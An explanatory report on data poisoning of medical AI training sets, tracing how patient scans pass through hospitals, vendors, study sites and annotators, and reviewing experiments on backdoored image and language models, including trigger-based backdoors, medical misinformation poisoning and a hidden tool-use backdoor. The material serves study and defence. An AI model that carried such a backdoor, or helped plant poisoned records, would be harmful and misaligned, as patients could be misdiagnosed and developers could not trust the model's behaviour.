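# Data Poisoning of Clinical AI Training Sets Through Vendors, Study Sites and De-identification

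## How patient data reaches an AI developer

Medical AI models learn from examples. To build software that finds tumours on chest CT scans, a developer collects many past scans, labels each one "tumour" or "no tumour", and runs a training program that adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. Developers rarely make the scans themselves and instead get them from hospitals, often through other organisations. The data supply chain consists of all the organisations and processing steps between the patient and the training set.

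Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. How easily someone could do this and whether the developer could tell depend on who handles the data before it reaches the developer and on the data's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who handled it and what they changed. Routes vary by project, but most include the stages that a single chest CT passes through.

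### From the scanner to the archive

Before the examination, the scanner fetches a worklist from the hospital's scheduling system. The worklist contains the patient's name, ID, sex and age, the type of procedure and the referring doctor, and the scanner copies these details into every image it makes. The images are in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format for medical images. DICOM's *Key Concepts*, an introduction on the standard's website, describes a DICOM object as a list of fields, one of which holds the pixels. The format is designed this way so that nobody can separate an image from its patient details by mistake.

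Some of the fields hold unique identifiers, or UIDs. A chest CT consists of many slices, each a separate object. According to pydicom's *DICOM Information Model*, the documentation of a programming library for DICOM files, all slices of one scan share a study UID for the imaging session and a series UID for the run of images within it, and each slice also has its own instance UID. A computer can use these numbers to reassemble the scan and tell it apart from others. Because the UIDs do not depend on the pixels, someone with the right software can change the picture and leave the UID as it was, or give a copied scan a new one.

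At this first stage, the scanner's operator can read everything and can mistype or alter the descriptive fields. The scan is fairly well recorded, because the scanner can send the hospital both the images and a report of the examination, with its start and end times, the images acquired and the radiation dose. If someone added a scan to the archive later, it would presumably have no such report, but the missing report would reveal this only if the hospital kept the reports and someone compared them with the images.

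The scanner sends the finished images to the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Once the archive confirms permanent storage, staff can safely delete the scanner's copy, so the archived version may soon be the only original. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the archive as the authoritative repository of a hospital's images and warns that the archive's many links to clinical systems, medical devices and affiliated health professionals may let attackers compromise the integrity of its data.

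Many people can therefore read the scan, including radiologists, other clinicians, technicians, administrators and sometimes an outside supplier. Michigan Medicine, for instance, views and stores all its radiology studies on a third-party vendor's system, according to *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*. Fewer people can change a stored scan, and the number depends on the permissions each hospital sets. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are less concerned about hackers than about insiders whose routine work includes entering data into these systems. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They also note that institutional archives often lack provenance tracking, without which a change may leave little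 trace.

A radiologist writes a report on the scan, which joins the patient's electronic health record alongside structured entries, such as laboratory results, and free-text notes by doctors and nurses. Developers use this material to label images and to train language models. Everyone who writes in the record can influence its contents, and so to some extent can the patient. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, that information patients supply themselves is open to manipulation, especially in telemedicine. For models that learn from clinical notes, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, advise developers to document which source systems the notes came from and which periods they cover. This would let a developer trace a fault to a system and a period, but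 not to a person.

### Leaving the hospital

*Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases* describes two ways that images leave the archive. Staff can search for patients by hand with a limited set of filters, or administrators can set the archive to forward images automatically to an outside application. Whoever writes the search decides which patients the model will learn from, and so can influence the dataset without editing any files. At Michigan, a database query for MRI scans of the head and neck returned 279,908 hits. The researchers then kept studies that had a radiology report, at least two types of image and uncorrupted data. Filters like these catch incomplete records but would pass a complete record that contains a false finding.

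The hospital may then send the chest CT directly to a developer. If the hospital is a study site, meaning that it enrols participants in a clinical trial or research study and supplies their data, it may instead send the scan to the organisers. Or it may supply the scan to a data vendor, a company that collects, licenses or resells patient data. A vendor that resells data collected by others is a broker, and a developer who buys from a broker is at least two steps away from the hospital.

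One direct transfer is publicly known because Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, looked into it. According to the regulator's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, the radiology network I-MED gave patient data to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, between April 2020 and January 2022. I-MED shared fewer than 30 million imaging studies, including CT scans, and a similar volume of reports (the regulator published no exact figure for the studies). I-MED first de-identified the data by removing or replacing details that could reveal who a patient is. It replaced names and ID numbers with coded values, shifted dates by a random amount, grouped unusual values together and blanked out text in and around the images. The regulator found the data sufficiently de-identified and closed its inquiries.

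Annalise.ai found a very small number of cases in which personal information had slipped through, and reported them to I-MED. A developer can therefore catch some errors by inspecting the data it receives, but a wrongly labelled scan is harder to spot than a patient's name that should have been removed. The contract terms that the OAIC lists all protect privacy. They barred Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely and tell I-MED if personal information arrived. Other clauses may have covered the accuracy of the data, but the OAIC, as a privacy regulator, had no particular reason to mention them.

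Data that reaches a developer through study sites can be harder to trace back to its source. In *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database* (2026), Sauron, Lazarus and colleagues turned the French part of EURAD, a multicentre study of MRI scans of women with pelvic masses, into a dataset for AI. Of 947 patients, they excluded 118 because software could not process their DICOM files and 116 because they lacked the necessary images, which left 713. In the original study, each patient had a code made up of a hospital number and a patient number. The team shuffled the list, gave each patient a new random number and destroyed the table linking the old codes to the new numbers. They also replaced the UIDs that identify individual images with random values and changed every date to 1 January of the same year.

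The software logged each file it opened and saved. The team checked the log for errors and then destroyed it too, because it linked the old file names to the new ones. The source folder held more than 2.2 million files, too many to check every field by hand, so Sauron and colleagues relied on automatic checks and random inspection. Their institution's data protection officer accepted the result as anonymous. This anonymization also means that if one hospital's scans later turned out to be faulty, a developer with the finished dataset would have no patient code to identify them.

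Many hospitals de-identify images with less control over the process. Galbusera and Cina (2024) observe in *Image annotation and curation in radiology* that most programs for viewing a PACS can export anonymised files, but typically give the user little control over how the files are anonymised. What the next recipient can still check depends on how closely the export follows DICOM's detailed rules for de-identification.

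### Labels, formats and pooling

The chest CT now needs a label. Annotators may assign the whole scan to a category or outline a tumour slice by slice. For the MedFMC collection of medical images, the first labels came from medical trainees, blood test results or an earlier model's predictions, and senior specialists handled the second stage, according to *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation*. Annotators need only read the image, but they write the label, and a false label can do damage even if the image is unchanged. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists label modification as a form of poisoning in *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), which examines an invented X-ray project. Projects differ in the records they keep of labelling. Software can track versions of a dataset, and a team can have several experts label the same scan and look into their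 disagreements.

Developers also tend to convert the files, because DICOM is cumbersome for machine learning. They prefer research formats such as NIfTI, which holds a whole scan in one file, or ordinary image formats such as PNG. The descriptive details usually go in a separate text file, whereas DICOM keeps the picture and patient details together. The pixels may change as well. The Michigan team, for example, rescaled its images to 256 by 256 pixels and made the slices thicker. Because these steps are routine, a mismatch between the developer's copy and the hospital's original is not evidence of tampering.

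The data is then pooled with data from other sources. Abtahi and colleagues write that training data for healthcare AI can come from hundreds of collection points. In their example, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 records each and one of them slips in 250 altered records, which make up 0.025% of the total. Laboratory experiments suggest that a few hundred altered records can be enough to poison a model. ENISA describes a hypothetical project that draws on a single medical practice, and even there, those who handle the data at the collection stage include radiologists, data scientists, engineers, network administrators and a cloud provider. The agency rates the integrity of the data as critical and recommends a log that ties every action, including viewing, to a person. Real systems may fall well short of this.

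Finally, the developer splits the dataset. ENISA's example uses 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 10% for a final test. The test is informative only if its images are independent of the training images. If the same patient or image appears in both sets, a problem called data leakage, the model can score well by recognising that patient or image, and the measured accuracy is too high. Developers usually prevent this by keeping all of a patient's images in one set. This requires reliable patient codes, and a patient whose images come from two suppliers may have two codes.

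### Poisoning, tampering and accident

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, sets out three aims that people who poison training data can have. The crudest is to lower the model's accuracy in general, which ordinary testing should reveal. Another is to cause errors only on chosen cases, such as one type of tumour or one group of patients. Because these errors affect a small part of the test set, they may not show in the average, so Berghoff and colleagues advise developers to choose their test measures with care.

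The third aim is a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, perhaps a small mark in the corner of the image, to some training scans and labels them all "no tumour". The model learns to associate the mark with that label. It performs normally on scans without the mark, and natural scans hardly ever contain it, so the results of a test on clean data look normal.

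If the altered scans enter before the developer randomly splits the data, about a tenth of them will end up in the test set with their false labels. The model's wrong answers on those scans will then count as correct.

Poisoning differs from tampering with a scan at the moment of diagnosis. In tampering, the model is sound and the attacker alters the image it is about to read, which affects that patient. Poisoning happens months or years earlier and can affect any later patient whose scan fits the pattern. Chang and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker controls the training data or the data the model receives in use. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), also separates them, as "poisoning" and "evasion". Backdoors can involve both, because someone usually has to place the trigger in the later scan. This isn't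 necessary if the trigger occurs naturally, such as a trait shared by a group of patients.

Accidental contamination is harder to separate from poisoning because it can enter at every point described above. Operators mistype names, annotators mislabel scans, exports fail halfway and duplicates get included. Berghoff and colleagues cite figures suggesting that as many as 30% of the labels may be wrong in some datasets, though not specifically medical ones. A tired annotator and a malicious one can produce identical mislabelled files, so the file alone does not show whether the error was deliberate. A pattern of errors might, because honest mistakes tend to scatter, but a misconfigured scanner or a badly briefed annotator can also produce very regular ones.

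### Whether it has happened

A news search and a search of PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, found no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical training set as of early December 2026, though two searches cannot establish that it has never happened. The specialist literature is consistent with this result. Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies, took their success rates from laboratory experiments, and describe their eight attack scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Goh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the clinical stakes are "not theoretical", but their evidence of poisoning is also experimental.

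A real case might stay hidden. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take six to twelve months and sometimes years, but this is expert judgement, since nobody has real cases to measure. A hospital that found the altered records could easily attribute them to a labelling fault.

Misuse of patient information comes to light more readily than poisoning does. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, November 2026) describes a privacy incident that Weill Cornell Medicine discovered that September. Galbusera and Cina note that both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US health privacy law HIPAA require organisations to report data breaches. It is much less clear that these duties would expose a corrupted training set, particularly one like the EURAD dataset, which its institution considers anonymous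 and therefore outside the GDPR.

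## What a few altered records do to a trained model

Researchers have no documented case to study, so they poison their own training sets and test the resulting models. Their experiments show that a small number of altered samples can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its ordinary test scores. The results differ on how small that number can be and on whether a larger dataset gives any protection.

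### How a model learns a rare trigger

A model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training sample, with an input x (a scan, say) and a label y, a loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. Training searches for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible. If a dataset holds n clean samples and m poisoned ones, that total is

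L(θ) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ ℓ(θ; x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the clean samples and the second over the poisoned ones. The training program treats both alike, so it fits a false label just as it fits a true one.

When m is tiny compared with n, the first sum swamps the second if the two pull the same parameters in opposite directions, but with a backdoor they mostly don't. Take a very simple model that gives each scan a tumour score by adding up the visual evidence and then adding one more term, v × t. Here t is 1 if the scan has a small mark in the corner and 0 if it has none, and v is a parameter that starts at zero. On a clean scan the term is zero whatever the value of v, so clean scans don't change v. A poisoned scan shows a tumour and the mark but is labelled "no tumour", so training can reduce its loss by making v more negative. After enough poisoned scans, the negative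 term outweighs the visual evidence of a tumour when the mark is present. The poisoned scans also push down the weight that the model gives to real tumours, but thousands of correctly labelled scans push it back up.

The same example suggests why the number of clean scans may not matter. Training usually processes the data in batches of B samples and adjusts the parameters after each batch, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. If each poisoned scan pulls on v with average strength g, and the program goes through the whole dataset E times, v moves by roughly E × m × g × η/B, which does not depend on the number of clean scans, n.

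Real networks do not reserve a parameter for each feature, so training on clean scans that contain something like the mark, such as a letter showing left or right, will weaken the mark's effect. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the extra steps that come with more clean data weaken it further. The formula gives a reason to expect the number of poisoned samples to matter more than their share of the training set, but only experiments can show how far that holds.

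The backdoor hardly changes the model's average accuracy because it has no effect on scans without the mark. Suppose 250 marked scans enter a dataset of a million, and about 25 of them end up among the 100,000 test scans. Those 25 can shift the measured accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points. The developer would have to test the model on many marked scans to see the backdoor, and so would need some idea of what the mark looks like.

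### Wrong labels, altered images and false text

The simplest form of poisoning is to put a wrong label on an unaltered scan. Such a scan has no trigger to set it apart, and the model also trains on all the correctly labelled scans that resemble it, so a few hundred wrong labels spread over a million scans should do little. The same few hundred could do a lot of harm if they all concerned a rare tumour with only a few hundred correct examples. A radiologist who reread the scans would notice the errors.

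A second reading helps less when the attacker has altered the image and the label is correct. Chang and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker can alter samples but cannot assign their labels. A vendor would be in this position if the developer's own annotators labelled its scans. The vendor might add the mark only to scans that show no tumour. The annotators would correctly write "no tumour", and the model could still learn to treat the mark as a sign of health. It would probably learn this more slowly than from wrong labels, because it can already predict the label from the healthy anatomy, which leaves little loss for the mark to reduce.

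A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so each token acts as the label for the text before it. Reviewers therefore have no separate label to check, and a model trained on a false sentence about a drug learns to repeat it. Developers often train the model further on pairs of questions and example answers, a step called instruction tuning. An attacker can poison this step with a fluent answer that recommends the wrong treatment, which only a reviewer with medical knowledge can detect.

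### Backdoors in medical images

*Explainability Matters* (2021) describes a backdoor in a model that reads chest X-rays. The experiment used a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, with 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases. The trigger was a patch one to four pixels wide. The researchers trained the model, a standard image network called DenseNet-121, four times with different random starting points.

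The researchers measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On X-rays with the trigger, the model matched the attacker's labels with an AUROC of 1.000 at every patch size, even a single pixel. On unaltered X-rays it scored between 0.824 and 0.851, against 0.846 for a model trained on clean data. A hospital that tested the poisoned model on unaltered X-rays would therefore have seen a drop of about 0.02 at most, and no drop with the larger patches.

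Measured against the true diagnoses, the model's AUROC on triggered X-rays fell to 0.704 with the three-pixel patch and 0.727 with the four-pixel patch, but stayed at 0.824 with the two smallest patches. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, so these figures do not directly show how many patients it would misdiagnose.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports attacks on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of very small chest X-rays of children, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The success rate is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of the X-rays and 91.7% of the photographs. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 100% and 97.2%. The standard PneumoniaMNIST training set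 has 4,708 images, so 1% is only about 47. But the images are usually just 28 pixels wide, and a trigger covers far more of each one than it would of a full-size X-ray.

Attack success rose with the share of poisoned images, but the dataset's size was fixed, so the number of poisoned images rose too. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two matters. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones.

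Models that learn from images and text together may also be vulnerable. One such model, MedCLIP, learns from chest X-rays and medical text that need not come from the same patient. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) reports an attack on MedCLIP that used three collections of chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues tried two patches and also a subtler transformation of the image, because an ordinary trigger stands out on an X-ray. They report that the attack reduced the model's performance whether they aimed for a particular wrong answer or for any error.

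In practice, the trigger would also have to survive any image processing between the scanner and the model. A one-pixel mark could disappear if a developer shrank the images, as many do, or compressed them. A larger mark would be more likely to survive but easier for a person to see.

### False medical text

In the best-known medical experiment on language models, the attack needed no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. In the test with false claims about vaccines, that share came to 2,000 articles, or about one million tokens out of 100 billion, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according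 to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were false. It trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, of which much smaller fractions were false. An OpenAI model wrote the false articles, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000 of them. The team then gave each trained model short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and people reviewed hundreds of the passages it wrote. The lowest rate of false tokens at which the team found a significant rise in harmful answers was 0.001%.

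The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, a result NYU Langone, the team's own institution, called unexpected. One likely reason is that the benchmarks are broad. MedQA, for example, tests a model on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from across medicine, and few of them would touch the topics the team had poisoned.

Alber and colleagues' experiment used articles of the kind anyone might post on the web, so it does not show what false entries in patient records would do. Even the larger models were small by current standards. The experiment is still a warning for hospitals, because developers usually build clinical models from ones already trained on web text.

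In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) used notes from a real hospital. They took BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and trained it further on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. These notes were clean, but the set of questions and answers they then used for instruction tuning was poisoned. Another language model had written fluent answers that included a wrong treatment. For example, where the right answer for pain was Tylenol, an answer gave mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy.

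After this step, BioGPT recommended the wrong treatments much more often. When asked about a drug for diarrhoea in a breast cancer patient, one poisoned model recommended mesna instead of the correct answer, loperamide, and added an accurate remark about how mesna protects the bladder. Automatic measures of fluency did not reveal the change, because the answers were about as coherent as before and, by one measure, more fluent.

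The experiment shows that a small clinical model will repeat false treatment advice from its instruction data, but not that altered notes would have the same effect. A version of BioGPT that was not trained on the Mayo notes also learned the false advice. Das and colleagues do not say how many poisoned answers they used, and they give the rise in wrong treatments only as a chart, so their work cannot show how many are enough. They also tested a second attack, which edits the finished model's parameters directly and so is not data poisoning.

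Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, did vary the amount of poisoned data. They took 1,200 notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive care records, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they prepared a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. They then fine-tuned several language models on these answers, which means training finished models a little further.

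GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of test patients after training on normal answers and for 20.4% after training on harmful ones. It recommended a dangerous drug combination for 0.5% of patients after normal training and 60.2% after harmful training. Its scores on medical benchmarks changed little. The biggest drop on MedQA was from 81.9% to 78.9%, and the model trained to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than the one trained on normal answers.

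This attack needed a large share of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned answers grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the answers were harmful. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks take a higher concentration of poisoned data than the simpler tasks in earlier research. The attack probably needed so much partly because it had no trigger. Clean and poisoned samples contained the same questions about similar patients but opposite answers, so each clean sample counteracted the poisoning.

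### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system regardless of the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their figures come from their review of 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025, not from their own experiments. Their results by type of model are as follows.

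| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Dataset size | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 250–500 | 60–80% | 1 million to 100 million tokens | Instruction tuning on standard collections of general text |
| Language model trained on human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | Artificial feedback in controlled experiments |
| Convolutional network (a common type of image model) | 100–500 | 70–95% | 10,000 to 1 million images | Variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, and some medical images |
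| Vision transformer (a newer type of image model) | 200–400 | 65–85% | 100,000 to 1 million images | General image benchmarks |
| Language model trained jointly by several institutions | 250 | 60% or more | 10,000 samples per institution | A simulation with one malicious participant |
| Agent that learns by trial and error | 150–300 | 65–80% | 10,000 to 50,000 episodes | Simulated environments |

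Only the convolutional networks were tested on any medical images, and Abtahi and colleagues do not separate those results from the ones for CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday photographs. They list "clinical documentation and diagnosis" as the application of the first type of model, but the experiments on it used general text. None of their eight attack scenarios gets a "high" confidence rating, which they reserve for scenarios with direct support from healthcare studies.

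Some of the references do not fit the figures either. For vision transformers, the table cites *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, about two years before vision transformers appeared. For joint training by several institutions, it cites a paper on ordinary instruction tuning, the same one it cites for the first type of model. The numbers may come from further studies listed in an appendix. The table supports the view that a few hundred samples have often been enough in laboratory tests, mostly outside medicine, but it does not establish a range for clinical models.

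Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why extra clean data fails to dilute the poison, but the better explanation is that clean samples without the trigger hardly affect the parameters that respond to it. Developers commonly go through a dataset three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples are processed a total of 750 to 1,250 times. Repetition can strengthen a backdoor, as the factor E in the formula above suggests, but it cannot explain the lack of dilution, because the model processes the clean samples three to five times as well and the ratio between the two stays the same.

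### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens.

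An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned the backdoor, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though these documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

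The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it to reply in German when a trigger appeared. At all three sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference. Both models saw each example only once, so repetition cannot explain these results.

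The required number depended on other settings. Changing only the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo varied the number needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 therefore describes one experiment and should not serve as a general threshold.

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during training, but it is a poor stand-in for a wrong diagnosis. The model only has to stop making sense, and any doctor would notice at once. A dangerous diagnostic backdoor would have to produce a believable report that left out a tumour but kept other findings intact. The trigger in the experiment was also an artificial phrase that would rarely appear in clean text. A trigger based on a patient's age or a common phrase would appear in many clean records that taught the model the correct answer.

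The other two behaviours are somewhat closer to the clinical case, because the model still writes sensible text and changes only in one particular respect. However, none of the experiments involved medical images or diagnosis, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a large dataset protects a hospital, but they do not show that 250 altered scans could hide a tumour.

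### Count or proportion

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the range of 100 to 500. It describes 161 training runs in which researchers tried to make Qwen3-4B, a small language model, secretly use a software tool when its input contained a trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, by their standard of at least 90% success, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data. Backdoors were common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict which runs produced one. Near the boundary, chance differences between runs decided the outcome.

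The 90% standard is stricter than the 60% that Abtahi and colleagues use, which explains some of the gap. The task was also harder than writing gibberish because the model had to carry out a specific action. *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' experiments that the number of poisoned examples still determines the outcome in very large datasets.

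Proportion matters more for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a language model becomes at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately follows a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × εᵃ

The researchers estimate the constants C and a from their experiments, and both can change as training goes on. Here no trigger separates the corrupt text from the rest, so clean and corrupt tokens affect the same predictions, and adding clean text reduces the damage.

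Most of the disagreement comes down to whether the clean data contradicts the poison. When the poison relies on a rare trigger, the clean data mostly does not contradict it, so the number of poisoned samples is the better guide. When the poison gives a different answer to an ordinary question, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the clean samples do contradict it, so the number of clean samples should matter too. Alber and colleagues' experiment may fall in between, since false articles about a vaccine compete mainly with other text about that vaccine rather than with the rest of The Pile. If so, misinformation about a rarely mentioned drug should require fewer articles than misinformation about a common one.

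For medical images, the idea that roughly the same number of altered records is enough whatever the dataset's size is still an inference from text models and from how training works. Researchers could test it directly by adding the same 250 altered X-rays to datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million images and comparing the results. Abtahi and colleagues say that convolutional networks need roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images at both ends of that range, but they cite a general paper on backdoors, not a medical experiment.

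### What later training removes

Developers usually train a model further before hospitals use it, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned models on clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell, though how fast depended on how they had introduced the poison. In one fine-tuning test where all the poisoned examples came first, the rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 further examples.

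Training aimed at the backdoor worked much faster. For the models that switched to German, the team added examples of German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 of these brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and with a smaller model the backdoor almost vanished. But the team knew which behaviour to correct, and a hospital that did not suspect a backdoor would have no reason to collect such examples.

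*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also suggests that few backdoors survive when little of the training data is poisoned. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training. The researchers ran each of these tests only once.

Other results are less reassuring. Alber and colleagues took a model poisoned with 0.1% false text and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers, but found no significant fall in harmful statements. Telling a model to follow the best medical evidence, or giving it relevant research abstracts, did not help either, although these models had not been trained to follow instructions and a modern chatbot might respond better. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models.

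Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning matters to hospitals that buy a general medical model and adapt it to their own patients. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to a vendor's training data, and the backdoor survives in every hospital that fine-tunes the vendor's model. The evidence from experiments on language models is mixed. A hospital's fine-tuning might remove the backdoor by chance, but if its data never included the trigger, little in that training would directly change the model's response to it.

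## Data vendors and study sites as points of entry

A few hundred altered records can affect a model only if they reach the training set unnoticed. An attacker has a good opportunity to slip them in through purchased data, because the developer usually has nothing to compare that data with.

### What a buyer receives and can check

A vendor of chest CTs would typically deliver the image files, their reports or labels, and a table with each patient's code, age, sex and diagnosis. The buyer can open the files, count the patients, compare the table with the images and pay a radiologist to reread some of the scans. These checks will find broken files, missing scans and many labelling mistakes, but they won't show whether the patients exist or whether anyone has altered a scan since it was taken. A radiologist also can't always tell from the image whether a nodule was benign, and the buyer can't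 see the hospital record containing the biopsy result that would settle the matter.

Auditors with access to hospital records can do much more. The organisers of a Japanese surgical register audited 45 or 46 hospitals a year, about 5% of those certified, according to *Validation of data quality in a nationwide gastroenterological surgical database*. They picked 20 cases at random from each hospital and compared the register's entries with the medical records, either on site or using copies the hospital sent. The hospitals anonymised the copies in a way that still let the auditors match each one to its entry.

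Twenty cases are plenty to expose a hospital that invented most of its patients, but too few to find a small number of altered records. If a share f of the records is false, a random sample of n records contains at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose one hospital mixes 250 altered records with 20,000 genuine ones. A sample of 20 would include at least one altered record only about 22% of the time, and auditors would have to check about 240 to raise the chance to 95%. Comparing the sampled records with the hospital's own also works only if the hospital's records are correct. If someone altered a scan in the hospital's archive, the submitted copy will match it.

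A buyer of de-identified data can rarely do even the small audit, because it cannot ask for a particular patient's record and may not know which hospitals supplied the data. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who studies health outcomes, told The Hospitalist that it is not unusual for the owner of a private database to keep its sources confidential, whereas public sources such as Medicare records are transparent.

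One bad source can also reach many customers. A vendor can sell the same scan to many developers, each of which may sell a model to many hospitals. Buying from a second vendor does not always protect a developer, because different brokers can sell the same images, as Truong, Khun Jush and Lenga (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Pretrained Vision Embeddings for Near- and Duplicate Detection in Medical Images*.

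### Who could alter the data

A dishonest vendor can falsify a dataset with access only to its own files. It controls the images, the labels, the patient table and the description of how the data were collected, so it can make them consistent with each other. Its motive is more likely to be money than sabotage. For instance, it might invent patients to make a dataset larger. The buyer would then be training on false data, although this would not be poisoning in the strict sense, because the vendor would not care how the resulting model behaved.

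An honest vendor can also deliver altered data if an outsider breaks into its systems or an employee acts alone. The attacker needs write access to the stored dataset or the software that prepares it, not just the read access that is enough for a privacy breach. The buyer could not tell from the files whether the vendor was complicit, but an honest vendor has every reason to help with an investigation. If it kept the hospitals' original files, it could compare them with what it sold.

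To poison a training set, an insider at a source hospital needs only a job that involves adding or editing data and a general idea of what kind of model will be trained on it. Abtahi and colleagues assume that the insider cannot touch the model's code, the training computers or any privileged controls. Possible motives include harming a particular group of patients, discrediting the hospital's AI, damaging a competitor and personal gain. An insider can change only the hospital's own records and cannot choose which ones a vendor selects. But the altered records do come from that hospital, so a vendor that checks their origin will find nothing wrong.

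Some developers hire an outside company to label their data. Its annotators work only with the images and the labelling software, so they cannot add patients, but they can choose which scans to mislabel. If they always mislabelled scans that shared some visible feature, the model could learn that feature as a trigger even though no one had altered an image. A second annotator could catch the wrong labels if the two worked independently, but if both worked for the same contractor, a dishonest manager could instruct them to mislabel the same scans.

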